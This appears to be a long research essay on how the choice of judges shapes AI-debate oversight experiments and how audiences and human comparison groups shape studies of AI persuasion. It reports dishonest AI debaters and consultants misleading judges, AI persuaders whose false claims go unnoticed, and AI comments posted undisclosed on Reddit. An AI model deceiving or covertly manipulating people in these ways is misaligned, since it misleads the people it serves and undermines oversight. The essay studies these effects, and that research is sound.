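Suppose debate raises nurses' accuracy from 70% to 85% and the public's from 50% to 75%. The nurses are still more accurate, but they gained 15 points and the public gained 25, so the difference in gains is −10 points. Part of this difference may be a ceiling effect, since the nurses had less room to improve.

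Testing whether debate helps one pool of judges more than another takes many judgments. If accuracy is near 75% and judgments are independent, a study needs about 590 judgments for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gain from debate in one pool. It needs about 2,350 for the same chance of detecting that the gain is 10 points larger in one pool than in another, because the estimate combines the random error of four averages, each based on only a quarter of the judgments. Michael and colleagues collected 413 judgments in total, and the main test by Khan and colleagues had 953.

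Random sampling would show that the pools differ, but not why, because nurses differ from the public in age and schooling as well as medical knowledge. Practice is easier to study because researchers can assign it. They could recruit one pool, train a random half and give both halves the same transcripts.

Khan and colleagues ran a similar comparison with AI judges. They had three models judge the same debates, and GPT-4 Turbo was more accurate than the two weaker models whether the debaters were strong or weak. Even so, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) noted that the literature lacked explicit comparisons between judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) and the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues used human judges and grouped them by their beliefs, but neither compares experts with laypeople.

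### Practised judges or newcomers

The main reason to use practised judges is that real overseers would probably be practised too, since a company that relied on debate to supervise its models would have little reason to choose people who had never seen one. Training might also prevent many of the mistakes that Michael and colleagues recorded. In 38% of the debates where the judge chose wrongly, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% the judge stopped after a single round, before either debater could rebut the other. Newcomers make such mistakes while they learn the format, so a study that uses only newcomers may underestimate how well debate works.

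But practised judges may learn the regularities of the task instead of how to find the truth. The feedback sessions in Michael's study produced tips for dealing with GPT-4, such as asking it to summarise the whole story, because a debater arguing for the wrong answer might give away the right one. That tip works on a clumsy liar, but a judge's success with it is little evidence of how they would do against a good one. While preparing the coding pilots, the researchers tried giving the honest and dishonest debaters different instructions, but the two sides then always differed noticeably in style or formatting. An experienced judge could have used such differences without understanding any code. In the pilots themselves, both sides received the same instructions. Michael's judges also knew that their job was to pick the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct, so they could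 learn how such writers think. An overseer with a real question could not use that skill, because nobody has marked an answer in advance.

The feedback judges receive is another difference from real oversight. Judges can learn from their mistakes only if somebody knows the right answers, and debate is meant for cases where nobody does. Michael's team gave feedback throughout, partly to see how well debate works when everyone involved is skilled at it. Khan and colleagues gave feedback only on easy questions and then tested the judges on hard ones, which is closer to what a developer could do.

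Practice has modest measured effects. The Mechanical Turk workers in Parrish and colleagues' single-turn experiment gained about four points, whether or not they had arguments to read. Across the successive experiments that Khan's team ran with GPT-4 debaters, accuracy in debates that judges only read stayed between 86% and 92%. Practice after the initial training therefore probably added little, unless the later questions were harder. Neither result shows how much the initial training helped.

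Researchers could find out how much experienced judges rely on tricks by training them on one kind of debater and testing them on another, with newcomers judging the same transcripts. The coding pilots moved experienced judges to a new subject, but they could not answer this question because each pilot had ten debates and no newcomers for comparison, and the debaters could hardly lie.

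## What judges already believe, and how panels are mixed

Judges in the reading experiments had little reason to favour either answer before the debate, because they had never seen the story. But many people made up their minds about vaccines and climate change long ago, and a judge with a false belief makes different mistakes from a judge who doesn't know the answer.

A judge who knows nothing about a question with two possible answers will guess right about half the time, but a judge with a false belief can do much worse, and judges who share that belief will tend to get the same questions wrong. More information helps a judge who doesn't know the answer, but it may not correct a false belief, because people tend to think better of an argument when they already agree with its conclusion. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026) study this link between prior belief and perceived argument quality,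 and Carro and colleagues cite their work as part of the evidence that human judges are not neutral.

Both problems can occur in one experiment. Michael and colleagues sorted their judges' mistakes by cause, sometimes assigning several causes to one mistake. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In 24%, the adviser had exploited the judge's false intuition. False intuitions also contributed to 29% of the wrong verdicts after debates, so adding an opponent did not eliminate that problem.

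A true general belief doesn't guarantee a right answer either. Someone convinced that masks work may reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. Researchers therefore need each judge's answer to the exact question before the debate, and preferably the judge's confidence too. In a group that starts at 50%, everyone could be guessing, or the two halves could be sure of opposite answers.

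### Mainstream and sceptical judges

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Rahman and colleagues, tested debate on people with opposing beliefs about COVID-19. The researchers surveyed 650 Americans on Prolific and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views, and half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective. The judges decided whether claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles were true. They answered at the start and again after three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, which they could question. The consultant argued for the right answer about half the time.

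In the best-known results, judges' final accuracy was higher after debate than after consultancy, by 15.2 percentage points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones. These figures do not measure how much judges improved from before the debate to after it.

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after | Difference in final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
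| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Debate improved both groups by the same amount, about 7 points. The two headline figures differ because consultancy made mainstream judges worse and sceptical judges better. The experiment therefore suggests that a single unreliable adviser does more harm to people with mainstream beliefs, but it does not show that debate works better on them.

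The harm came from judges believing the AI consultant when it was wrong. Across the published subgroups combined, mainstream judges ended up right 86% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 29% when it argued for a falsehood, compared with 82% and 47% for sceptical judges. Perhaps people who distrust medical authorities also distrust a confident AI consultant, which would help them when it is wrong half the time.

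Debate would have less of an advantage if the consultant, which was wrong half the time, were more reliable. If judges responded to right and wrong advice as they did here, a consultant that was right about 74% of the time would bring mainstream judges to the 71% they reached after debate. For sceptical judges, a consultant that was right 63% of the time would be enough. These thresholds are rough, because judges might well trust a better consultant more.

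In the published version of the study, human judges also assessed claims about climate change, and debate's overall advantage was 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The advantage was 10 points for COVID-19, so it was presumably closer to 4 for climate change.

The COVID-19 comparison also has a weakness in its choice of judges. All 68 people judged consultancies first. The researchers then chose 51 of them to judge the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and more careful. Their initial answers were only about 2 points more accurate, so they probably did not know much more, but careful people may learn more from an argument. This selection could account for some of debate's 10-point advantage.

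The two groups also disagreed less about the claims than their labels suggest. Before hearing any arguments, sceptical judges were right almost as often as mainstream ones. Many of the claims, such as one about whether men have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to the virus, had little to do with what divided the groups. The experiment was therefore a fairly mild test of whether debate can overcome a false belief.

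### How the mix sets the headline

If a share m of the judges hold mainstream beliefs, debate's advantage over consultancy in the whole pool is

15.2m + 4.7(1 − m).

A pool split evenly between mainstream and sceptical judges, which is roughly what Rahman and colleagues had, gives a headline result of about 10 points. A pool that is 80% mainstream gives about 13, and one that is 80% sceptical gives about 7. A researcher could therefore nearly double the headline result by inviting different judges to the same debates. The improvement from before to after the debate would stay at about 7 points in all three pools, because mainstream and sceptical judges improved by the same amount.

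The 4.7-point advantage among sceptics could be due to chance (p = 0.2), and so could the difference between the two groups' advantages (p = 0.13 in an analysis that accounted for people judging several claims each). The effect of the panel's mix could therefore be larger than this calculation suggests, or close to zero.

With AI judges, the mix of true and false prior beliefs can determine whether debate or consultancy produces more accurate judgments. Carro and colleagues put either a true or a false general belief in Claude Sonnet 4's instructions and had it judge debates and consultancies. Given a true belief, it was right 93% of the time after debate and 75% after consultancy. Given a false belief, it was right 8% of the time after debate and 21% after consultancy. Debate strengthened the model's initial belief, while consultancy weakened it. The same calculation gives the following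 advantages for debate, in percentage points.

| Share of judges with mainstream or true beliefs | People judging COVID-19 claims | AI judges with assigned beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +13 | +12 |
| 50% | +10 | +3 |
| 20% | +7 | −7 |

In the half-and-half AI pool, neither format changed average accuracy by more than about 4 points. In consultancy, the small average change hid a 17-point fall among judges with true beliefs and a 10-point rise among those with false beliefs. Reporting results for each group would reveal these differences and let readers work out the effect for any other mix of people.

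### Judges balanced by belief

Carro and colleagues designed their experiments with people, which produced 507 judgments, to balance the judges' prior beliefs. For each of ten scientific and technological subjects, they wrote a true and a false general belief. They also wrote ten pairs of specific statements per subject, one true and one false in each pair, so that a person with the false general belief would tend to accept the false statement. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed is likely to believe that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. About half of the judges in each experiment began with the true general belief.

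This is a harder test than the COVID-19 claims, because the general belief bears directly on the answer. It also makes the answer key important. The researchers wrote all 100 pairs of statements themselves, and no experts checked them. If a statement marked as true is wrong or out of date, a judge who notices the problem is scored as mistaken.

After debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, or from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 people (p = 0.028). Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant, correct answers fell from 41 (51.3%) to 39 (48.8%), which could easily be chance.

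But the two groups started 10 points apart before either had seen an argument. With beliefs balanced, both should have started near 50%, so the debate group was probably unlucky in its draw of people or statements. A group that starts unusually low tends to drift back up even if nothing helps it. Measured from 50%, debate's gain is about 8 points, close to the 7 that Rahman and colleagues found. The debate group's final accuracy was 9 points higher than the consultancy group's, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The experiment supports debate, but the 16-point rise probably exaggerates how much it helps.

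The researchers also checked whether debate had corrected the general belief or only the answer to one question. A separate group read a debate on one pair of statements, then answered a question about another pair on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as those who answered the debated question. With only about 90 judges, that is not clearly better than guessing.

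### When more judges help

Since individual judges bring false beliefs, an obvious remedy is to ask several and take a vote. If three judges err independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

The first term covers all three judges being right, and the second covers the three ways in which exactly two can be right. A panel is right 64.8% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only 35.2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. Voting therefore moves accuracy further from 50%, and a 20-point difference between individual judges becomes a difference of almost 30 points between panels.

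This explains much of the most impressive result in the study by Carro and colleagues. They grouped people who had judged debates and counted each group's majority verdict. Accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they weighted each vote by the judge's stated confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final accuracy in any of their human experiments. But the individual judges in these groups had improved from about 47% to about 61%, crossing 50%. For independent panels of three, roughly the average size here, the formula predicts that this 13-point individual improvement becomes a gain of about 20 points, and the researchers observed 19. Most of the extra gain came from voting lowering the groups' accuracy before the debate.

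Final accuracy is the fairer measure of whether to use a panel. Majority voting beat the average individual by 1 or 2 points, and confidence-weighted voting did so by about 4. Weighting by confidence raised the number of correct groups only from 45 to 47 out of 72.

Judges' confidence was somewhat informative. Verdicts given with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but only about a quarter of verdicts were that confident. Weighting verdicts by confidence would make a panel less accurate on a question where the people with a false belief are the most confident. Judges in the COVID-19 experiment were overconfident after both debate and consultancy, especially when they reported confidence above 80%.

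The formula also assumes that judges make their mistakes independently. Suppose two thirds of the questions are easy, and each judge gets them right 80% of the time, while the rest involve a popular misconception, and each judge gets them right 20% of the time. Each judge is then right 60% of the time overall, but three judges reach 63.2% instead of the 64.8% the formula gives. The loss is greater for a very large panel, which gets almost every easy question right and almost every misleading one wrong, so its accuracy stops at about 67% instead of approaching 100%.

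*SLMJury*, the AI-panel study behind the formula for correlated errors, reports that its best three-judge panel scored only 0.06 points higher than its best single judge because the strongest judges made most of the same mistakes.

Shared errors are especially dangerous in debate because a debater can target them. Voudouris and colleagues (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries may reduce this risk. A dishonest debater needs only one argument to exploit a misconception that everyone on a panel shares, but that argument will fail with some members if their misconceptions differ.

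Mixing helps only if the groups have different weaknesses. For example, one group of judges might be right on 80% of questions about vaccines and 40% of questions about nuclear power, and another group might have the reverse pattern, so that every judge is right 60% of the time overall. A majority vote of three judges from the same group is then right 62.4% of the time, compared with 65.6% for two judges from one group and one from the other. The difference grows with panel size. A very large panel from one group scores about 50%, because it is almost always right on one subject and wrong on the other, while a very large panel with equal numbers from both groups is almost always right on both subjects.

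If the second group is instead right only 40% of the time on everything, adding its members makes the panel less accurate. Replacing one of three judges who are each right 60% of the time with a member of this group lowers the panel's accuracy from 64.8% to 55.2%.

The evidence that diverse panels do better comes from AI judges, not people. Carro and colleagues compared panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with panels drawn from five models and given different demographic profiles. After discussion, accuracy rose from 58% to 64% in the mixed panels and fell from 51% to 48% in the uniform ones. In the uniform panels, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong, while the mixed panels showed the reverse. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

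The two kinds of panel had the same split of true and false beliefs, so these results do not show the effect of balancing a panel by belief. AI judges are also not reliable stand-ins for people with particular beliefs. When Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o each human judge's background and COVID-19 beliefs, it was more accurate than the people it imitated but agreed with their verdicts in only 66% of debates, compared with 68% without that information.

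Human panels may not need to discuss a debate before they vote. In one experiment by Carro and colleagues, small groups discussed the debate they had read for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Before the discussion, 80 of the 127 people had the right answer, and afterwards 79 did. Collecting separate votes is cheaper and avoids the risk that a confident speaker persuades everyone of the same wrong idea.

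### An equal vote for error

Balancing a panel by belief gives people who are wrong as many votes as people who are right. In Foreign Press' *Repetition of Climate-Skeptic Claims Can Undermine Even Strong Climate Advocates*, the researcher Jiang warns that when news coverage gives opposing voices equal exposure, the evidence and support for each side sound equal, although almost all climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. A jury with half its seats reserved for climate sceptics could leave the same impression, particularly if it reported a split verdict.

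The complaint matters little for an experiment, because nobody adopts the panel's verdict. Researchers recruit extra sceptics for the same reason that doctors testing a drug recruit sick people. If a tenth of the population holds a false belief, a random sample of 400 judges contains about 40 people who hold it, and an estimate of their accuracy has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Balancing the pool gives a better estimate for each group, and the researchers can then weight the groups to match the population.

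A panel's mix matters more when its verdict decides something, such as which answer a developer rewards in training. How much accuracy a balanced panel loses then depends on how much less accurate the sceptics are on the questions at hand. In the COVID-19 experiment the loss would have been small after debate, when sceptical judges were right 69% of the time and mainstream judges 71%. After consultancy, the sceptics were more accurate. But if the question had been whether COVID-19 vaccines work at all, half of a balanced panel would have started with the wrong answer, and only the debate could have led the panel to the right verdict.

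How much debate could help depends on how firmly people hold false beliefs. *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues* gives some grounds for optimism, because it found that conversations with an AI made people less sure of their specific reservations about climate change. The effect did not depend on what they had believed beforehand, although it was smaller for Republicans, and between 35% and 40% of it remained after a month. But no opponent defended the reservations in that experiment, so a debate might move people less.

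Debate could also do some harm to judges who start out right, because it repeatedly exposes them to a false claim. Research described in Foreign Press found that repetition made climate-sceptical claims seem truer even to people who were highly concerned about climate change. Debate repeats the true claim as well, which may cancel this out. Among mainstream judges in the COVID-19 experiment, 9% of debates turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 23% of consultancies.

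To keep people with false beliefs off the panel, a developer would have to know which beliefs are false. Medical evidence settles that for vaccines, but then there is little need for a panel. Debate is meant for questions whose answers the supervisors do not know, so excluding one side could exclude the people who are right. A developer could instead test all candidates on settled questions from the same field and give more weight to those who do well. This would favour a sceptic who judges evidence carefully over a mainstream judge who believes whatever the chatbot says. It could still fail if the new question involves a misconception that the settled ones did not test.

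## Who is persuaded, and which humans the AI is compared with

Researchers who test whether AI persuades better than humans do need two samples of people, an audience and a set of human persuaders. Either sample can make the AI look more or less persuasive than it would with different people.

It is easy to overlook which humans the AI is compared with. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had people debate either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had some personal details about its opponent, it was the more persuasive debater 64.4% of the time, excluding pairs in which the AI and the human were equally persuasive. The human debaters were crowdworkers, so the result does not show how GPT-4 compares with human persuaders in general.

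### From random laypeople to elite debaters

The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with several kinds of human persuader. Its four experiments involved 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people recruited through Prolific. In the first three experiments, each person discussed one of ten British policy questions with an AI or a human, typically for 14 minutes, without knowing which. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were told to persuade by providing information. The table gives the persuasion effects in points on a 100-point scale.

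| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Humans' effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | Prolific users; £10 bonus for the best tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a four-round tournament; prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | At least semi-finalists at a major international competition; about 8 hours of paid research; same prizes | 8.3 | 4.6 |
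| 19 professional canvassers | Recruited from a British fundraising firm; £140 an hour; same prizes | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The last two columns add up to about 12.9 in every row because the researchers compared each group of humans with the same pooled estimate for AI. AI is 2.7 times as persuasive as random laypeople and about 1.6 times as persuasive as elite debaters, and a newspaper could accurately report either figure as a comparison with humans.

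The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, yet they did no better than the laypeople who came through the tournament. The tournament selected people for skill at this task and gave them about 13 conversations of practice. The canvassers had a week to read up on the issues but no practice on the platform. Experience in one setting may therefore not reliably predict who will be a strong rival in another.

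In the first two experiments, persuaders of the same kind differed little from one another, with a standard deviation of around 0.7 points. If canvassers vary as little, a different 19 from the same firm would probably have produced a similar average, even though 19 is a small sample. The bigger uncertainty is whether one firm represents the profession, or whether salespeople, negotiators or politicians would do better, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge.

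An average could also hide a few people who can match the AI. The researchers estimated an effect for each persuader in the first two experiments, and the highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI in those experiments. They adjusted the estimates towards each group's average because most persuaders held only about 10 to 25 conversations, so luck could make someone look much better than they were. Without that adjustment, three estimates were significantly above the AI's, but about 16 would have been by chance if every persuader had been exactly as good as the AI.

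### Paying people to persuade

One way to strengthen the human side is to pay persuaders for success. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025, also cited under the name Schoenegger), Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid quiz takers for correct answers and paid human persuaders when a quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting. For each question, a random draw determined whether the persuader had to promote the right or the wrong answer.

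Quiz takers followed the advice of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, 67.5% of the time and the advice of human persuaders 59.9% of the time. Claude helped people more than the human persuaders did when the advice was honest, and misled them more when it was dishonest. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Honest advice raised this to 82.4% with Claude and 78.0% with humans, while dishonest advice lowered it to 55.1% with Claude and 62.4% with humans.

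The human rivals were still ordinary Prolific users. Hackenburg and colleagues deliberately paid their random laypeople on the same terms, and that group was the weakest of the four. A bonus makes people try, but it doesn't give them practice or a talent for persuasion. The model also matters. When Liu, Salvi and colleagues tested DeepSeek v3, its overall lead over the earlier human persuaders was about 3 points and could have been due to chance, although it was significantly better than they were at promoting wrong answers.

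Claude's lead over the humans also shrank by about one point per question, from about 13 points at the start of the quiz to around 4 by the tenth question. Quiz takers seem to have learned to distrust it. After they had stayed confident in a right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. People who know more are more likely to have this experience, which could explain some of the difference, but the same should be true with human partners, and there compliance barely changed. Studies of first encounters may therefore overstate an AI's lead over humans once its audience has caught it misleading them.

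### Coached debaters and a slower AI

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to help the humans catch up by bringing back 43 of the elite debaters for about eight hours of coaching. The debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see both how much each of their own conversations had persuaded the other person and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation.

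AI still led them by 4.1 points. This figure is not comparable with the 4.6 points in the table, which uses an AI estimate pooled across three experiments. Within the first experiment alone, AI led the debaters by 6.0 points, so the gap appears to have narrowed by 1.9. But the debaters' effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. Much of the narrowing therefore seems to have come from AI doing slightly worse in the second experiment.

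Restricting the AI to roughly the elite debaters' message length and speed made much more difference. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Under the restriction, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than 2 points either way. The match in output wasn't exact, because people exchanged more messages with the restricted AI than with the debaters. Multiplying average message length by average number of turns gives roughly 350 words per conversation for the restricted AI, 280 for the coached debaters and 1,900 for the unrestricted AI.

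The fair comparison depends on the claim. The tie is evidence against the claim that AI argues better, because the AI was no more persuasive than people when it had to write about as much as they did. But a campaign using a chatbot would have no reason to slow it down, so the 4.1-point lead is the relevant result for that campaign. Even so, the experiment may have held the humans back, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, as a campaign worker could. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this limitation but did not test humans with prepared answers.

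The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This correlation between group averages doesn't prove that each extra claim changes minds, but it fits the result of slowing the AI down. Liu, Salvi and colleagues had suggested that Claude won partly by sounding certain, because its use of words such as "completely" and "totally" was associated with success. That does not explain the later experiments, in which AI won while using fewer such words than the humans.

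The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People whose partners made more false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that the partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). These people would be poor judges of whether an AI's argument is sound.

### Which audiences move

The audience changes the size of AI's lead at least as much as the choice of human rivals does. Hackenburg and colleagues combined all the human persuaders in the first two experiments and estimated AI's lead by how much people initially agreed with the position. AI led by 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of agreement, where three quarters of the audience agreed more, and by 3.7 points at the 75th. That 5-point difference is larger than the 3.6 points between random laypeople and elite debaters in the table.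 A study that recruited mostly supporters could therefore make AI look only slightly better than humans, even with weak human rivals.

Some of this is a ceiling effect. But AI was also better at winning over opponents. 48% of the people who began opposed to the position supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

Of the 14 audience characteristics the researchers tested, only starting attitude and knowledge about the issue clearly changed AI's lead. Knowledge mattered less, with a lead of 7.0 points at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 at the 75th. The researchers also divided people into 49 subgroups by these characteristics. AI's lead was statistically significant in 45 of them, ranging from 3.3 to 9.0 points. This is good evidence that no single group, such as the young or one party's voters, produced the overall result.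 It is weaker evidence about people who would never sign up to a survey site, because none of the subgroups included them.

An earlier and larger study also found that AI persuaded opponents much more than other people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with adults in Britain. The paper originally reported 76,977 participants, but a correction published in *Science* in February 2026 distinguished responses from participants, since one person could contribute more than one conversation. The AI moved opinion by 9.4 points on average, and by 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed. A study that admitted only opponents would therefore have found the same chatbots about 60% more persuasive.

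The researchers also tried to make AI more persuasive by giving it people's initial opinions and reasons, and in some conditions their age, gender and politics, so that it could tailor its arguments. Tailoring added only 0.43 points on average and never more than 1 point. So although knowing who is in the audience matters a great deal for predicting a study's result, information about individual people did little to help the AI persuade them.

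This study had no human persuaders. It measured the AI's effects against people who had no persuasive conversation, so the results show that AI can change minds but not that it does so better than a person. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues suggested that AI might surpass even elite human persuaders because it can produce so much information so quickly, and the 2026 experiments tested this.

The effect also varies by country and election. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which chatbots argued for a candidate in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Intended votes shifted by about 2 percentage points in the United States. In Canada and Poland, they shifted by around 10 points among people who had not initially supported the candidate. The researchers suggest that Americans had already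 heard so much about Donald Trump, and to a lesser extent Kamala Harris, that a few more facts made little difference. The smaller lead among well-informed people in the British experiments is consistent with this, but countries differ in many other ways, and the study can't separate the effects of those differences.

### From changed opinions to actions

People can change their minds about a cause without acting on it. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, each person talked to an AI, to one of 18 professional canvassers, or to an AI about something unrelated. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, which had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

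The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. This is a strong result because the money was real and the canvassers knew the cause. But a fundraiser's job is to raise much more than pennies, often from strangers who have not just received a bonus. The AI also had instructions to explain what a donation achieves, a strategy that had worked in earlier research. The experiment compares a chatbot with professionals working by text, and it may not predict who would raise more on a doorstep.

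In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. They collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 adults in Britain. People counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

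How much a version of the chatbot changed opinions was only weakly related to how many signatures it gained. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Providing facts about the issue was the best strategy for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

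These correlations are only limited evidence that opinion and action diverge. With only 15 combinations, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight strategies the range is wider. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they gained, which makes any relationship harder to detect. The better evidence is that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the increase in signing came mainly from people who already supported it.

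The ideal audience therefore depends on the outcome being measured. A study that recruits only supporters of a petition might find that a chatbot barely changes their opinions, and a researcher who measured nothing else would call it harmless. But the same chatbot could be gathering thousands of signatures from people who already agreed but had never got round to signing. A researcher studying opponents could make the opposite mistake and treat a large change in opinion as a sign that people will act.

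The persuasive effects also faded with time. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from all four experiments. Among the 2,782 who rated their opinions again, 5 to 10 months after the conversation, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero, and AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. When participants in the donation experiment received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

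How much of the effect fades depends partly on when researchers measure it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained after 41 days in the American election. About a seventh of AI's effect remained after the longer wait in the 2026 study. A campaign that talks to voters in the last week before an election can largely ignore this decay, but anyone writing a headline about lasting changes in public opinion has to account for it.

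### Being persuaded and picking a winner

All these experiments measured the opinions of the people who talked to the AI, and no opponent was there to answer its arguments. A debate audience hears both sides, and may admire a speaker it disagrees with.

In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested a language model in front of such an audience. Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took part in 100 written debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Each debate had six turns. Five people rated an anonymised version of each debate, naming a winner and scoring the debaters on 11 qualities, such as clarity and originality.

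The AI won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. It generally scored higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality. It scored about the same as them on most measures of substance, including evidence and how convincing the case was.

This is close to a draw. Even if all 500 verdicts were independent, the margin of error would be over 4 points either way, and the true margin is larger because the five people judging each debate read the same arguments. The ranking is also rough, since each human took part in only about five debates on average, while the AI took part in all 100.

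The two studies measured different things, so this result may not contradict the clear wins over elite debaters in the 2026 persuasion experiments. Llama 3.1 is also much older than the models in those experiments, and its human opponents could challenge what it wrote. Any of these differences could explain why it did no better than a draw. Researchers could find out which one matters by running the same model in both formats against the same debaters.

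The raters' opinions tended to move towards the side they had named as the winner, whether that side was human or AI. This suggests that judging and being persuaded are related, but doesn't show which comes first. People may name a winner because the argument convinced them, or adjust their opinion to fit a verdict they have just given. They may also favour a debater who defends a view they were already starting to accept.

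### Paid volunteers and everyone else

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who signed up to take paid surveys. They may read more carefully and be more open to a chatbot than the general public, in which case the experiments exaggerate what AI could do in a real campaign.

One referee who reviewed the study by Lin and colleagues for *Nature* wrote that someone who chooses to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually receptive, whereas real voters are distracted or cynical and may not want to talk to it at all. The researchers largely agreed. They added to the paper that it would be a major challenge to get voters to talk to a chatbot, particularly supporters of the other side, who had moved the most. They also wrote that people who join survey panels and choose studies about AI may be easier to persuade than others.

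Their own data give the concern some support. The chatbots had larger effects on people who trusted AI and smaller effects on people heavily involved in politics. If survey volunteers trust AI more than the average voter does, the experiments overstate the average effect. But the effect was still significant among people with little trust in AI, so it did not depend on a credulous minority.

The same referee doubted that a shift of 2 or 3 points on a 100-point scale could matter in a national election. The researchers replied that intended votes had also moved, by much more in Canada and Poland, and argued that such chatbots could have a meaningful influence if campaigns used them on a large scale. They had not measured actual votes. They told participants about the experiment before election day to avoid affecting the result.

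Whether a campaign could reach that scale is a separate question from how strongly people respond. Suppose a chatbot moves support by 10 points among the voters who talk to it, a third of that effect lasts until the election, and 5% of the electorate takes part. The overall shift is

0.05 × 10 × 1/3 ≈ 0.17 percentage points.

That shift could change the result of only a very close race. If the volunteers in the experiments were twice as persuadable as other people, the shift would be half as large. But if 1% of voters took part instead of 5%, it would be a fifth as large. Exaggerated effects among volunteers may matter less than the difficulty of getting voters to start a conversation.

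There is some evidence that people enjoy these conversations once they begin. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues paid participants the same fee whether they stayed for two exchanges or ten, and participants stayed for seven on average. But these people had already started a paid task, and the researchers doubt that many would sustain a demanding political discussion outside a survey.

Participants may also say only what they think the researchers want to hear. The follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues makes this less likely, because answers given to please a researcher would probably not last for months. The lasting effect was small, however, so the immediate ratings may still partly reflect politeness.

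### An experiment on people who had not volunteered

University of Zurich researchers ran their experiment, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), on Reddit users rather than paid volunteers. They used r/ChangeMyView, a community of almost 4 million users. Members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a symbol called a delta to replies that change their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers replied to 1,061 posts with AI-written comments without revealing that a machine had written them.

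Between 9% and 18% of the AI comments earned a delta, depending on how the researchers set up the model, compared with about 3% of human replies. The most successful version, at 18%, used guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, drawn from their earlier posts. A version given only the post reached 17%.

The 3% human benchmark covers every direct reply, including hasty ones, whereas each AI comment was selected from 16 competing drafts. Individual members who commented regularly and had already earned at least 30 deltas are a more demanding benchmark, but the two best versions of the AI still had a higher success rate than about 96% to 98% of them.

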